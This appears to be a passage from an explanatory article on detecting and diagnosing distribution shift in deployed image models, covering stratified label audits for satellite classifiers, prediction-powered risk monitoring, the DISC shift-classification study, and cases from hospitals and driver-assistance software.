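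A sample spread over all the images can miss a local failure. If the true accuracy is 80%, a random sample of 4,800 labels measures it to within about 1.1 points, 19 times out of 20. If accuracy then fell from 80% to 40% in one region that supplies 2% of the images, overall accuracy would drop by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The operator could instead divide the same 4,800 labels among 12 regions and four seasons, giving 100 to each combination. Each result would be accurate only to within about 8 to 10 points, but a fall of 40 points would be obvious. The land-use model in *WILDS* had this kind of local failure in Africa.

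Few operators can collect 100 labels everywhere. Methods that don't need labels can help them decide where to look first, and a screening tool such as TARDIS is better suited to this than to rejecting images.

Cheap labels from another model can also stretch the expensive ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the unlabelled inputs, then use the true labels to correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

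$$\hat R = \hat R_{\text{unlabelled}}^{\text{stand-in}} + \left(\hat R_{\text{labelled}}^{\text{true}} - \hat R_{\text{labelled}}^{\text{stand-in}}\right)$$

where "stand-in" means an error rate computed with the second model's labels. If the stand-in labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled images, and 10% on a labelled sample where the true rate is 15%, the estimate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. The second model may be poor. The estimate is still right on average, although it varies more.

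The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds a limit. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images with slowly increasing noise, giving it one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true average crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a version that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method without any labels never raised it. The stand-in labels therefore cut the delay from about 200 steps to about 160, a useful but modest gain, and detection relied mainly on the true labels.

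In their tests, Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which many operators would find too high. Averaging the error rate since deployment makes the alarm slower to react the longer a system has run. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 334 days to pass 15%. Restarting the average each season would avoid this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

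Audits and monitors of this kind require no assumption about how the world has changed, but the labelled images must be a random sample of the images in use. If surveyors visit only fields near roads, the audit measures accuracy only for those fields. The labels must also be correct and arrive in time. A crop label that depends on the harvest may come months after the decision it was meant to check.

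### Matching the remedy to the cause

How an operator should respond to a drop in accuracy depends on what caused it.

| Cause | Remedy | A tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Use another image, from a clear day or from a radar satellite, whose signal passes through cloud | Training on images in which the ground is invisible |
| Sensor fault or processing change | Recalibrate or correct the data | Paying for new labels when the ground has not changed |
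| New region | Collect labels there and retrain | Looking for a fault in data that are accurate |
| New class | Add the class to the label set, with examples | Collecting more examples of the old classes |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. An operator who responded to the Sentinel-2 offset of 2022 by retraining on the uncorrected files would have paid for new labels when subtracting the offset was enough. The new model would then have failed as soon as a supplier corrected the files. Adding labels can also reduce accuracy, as in the crop study by Goyal and colleagues, where mixing in American labels made a classifier worse on Indian fields.

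Because causes can overlap, the operator should start with the checks that take little effort, which are the file's processing record, the count of empty pixels and the cloud mask. It makes sense to use labels to find out whether the region or the set of classes has changed only once the data are sound.

Some monitors can roughly diagnose a shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones. The method then classifies the harmful shift as either a changed labelling rule or an extreme covariate shift. According to the paper, however, none of the recent monitors comes with a procedure for what to do next.

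### Can a detector name the kind of shift?

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a study from October 2025, tries to identify the kind of shift from the image itself. It starts from the premise that a single detection score discards the information needed to do this. If the score is the distance from the training data, a hazy image and an image of a solar farm may get the same score because they are equally far away, even though they lie in different directions.

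The study's method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. The researchers train it on normal images only. They add noise to a new image at several strengths, use the network to clean each noisy version, and compare the versions before and after cleaning on several measures, including pixel values, local structure and texture. This produces a long list of numbers for each image, which they feed to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples of each kind of shift, to identify the kind of shift.

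For CIFAR-10, the five kinds were images altered to fool a classifier, mirror images, images with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, they were five other datasets. The table shows how often each method identified the right kind. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary detector, one score | 53% | 23% |
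| Ten ordinary detectors together | 71% | 34% |
| DISC | 71% | 62% |
| DISC without labelled examples | 51% | 48% |

DISC has a large advantage on ImageNet but none on CIFAR-10, where ten ordinary scores combined do equally well. The CIFAR-10 result supports using more than one score, but not using the diffusion model in particular. DISC is also slower because it has to clean each image many times.

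The study supports its argument with a proof that different distributions can produce exactly the same scores, in which case no test based on the score can distinguish them. But the proof doesn't depend on the score being a single number, so it applies equally to DISC's long list of numbers, provided that different images can share the same list. Using more numbers makes shared lists less likely in practice but doesn't rule them out.

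For an operator, the bigger limitation is how the study defines a kind. Each kind is one dataset or one type of damage, so the classifier may have learned to recognise datasets, as fitted detectors did in Lee and Kang's experiments. The kinds also do not match remedies. A mirror image usually needs no action, and butterflies and digits are separate kinds but would both need a changed label set. Nobody has yet shown that DISC can distinguish haze from a sensor fault, or either from a new region.

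### Hospitals and roads

Hospitals face the same problem when they change scanners. Brightness in a magnetic resonance image has no fixed physical scale, so a model trained on one scanner may not work on another, and the hospital using the new scanner may have no expert labels to check it with. To test MOVAL in this case, Li and colleagues trained a model on 88 brain scans from one scanner to outline stroke damage, then used 565 scans from 12 other scanners as test data. They report that MOVAL cut the error in estimated performance by more than half across their outlining tasks, which also covered the heart and the prostate. The tests used stored scans, with the true outlines available for comparison.

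*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a shift that led the University of Michigan Hospital to switch off a widely sold model in April 2020. The model warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it began to raise false alarms after the pandemic changed the mix of patients. Frequent false alarms are hard to overlook, but if the shift had made the model miss patients instead, staff might have needed an audit to find out.

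On the road, there is no time to carry out an audit or wait for a clearer image. In October 2024 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. One question was whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.
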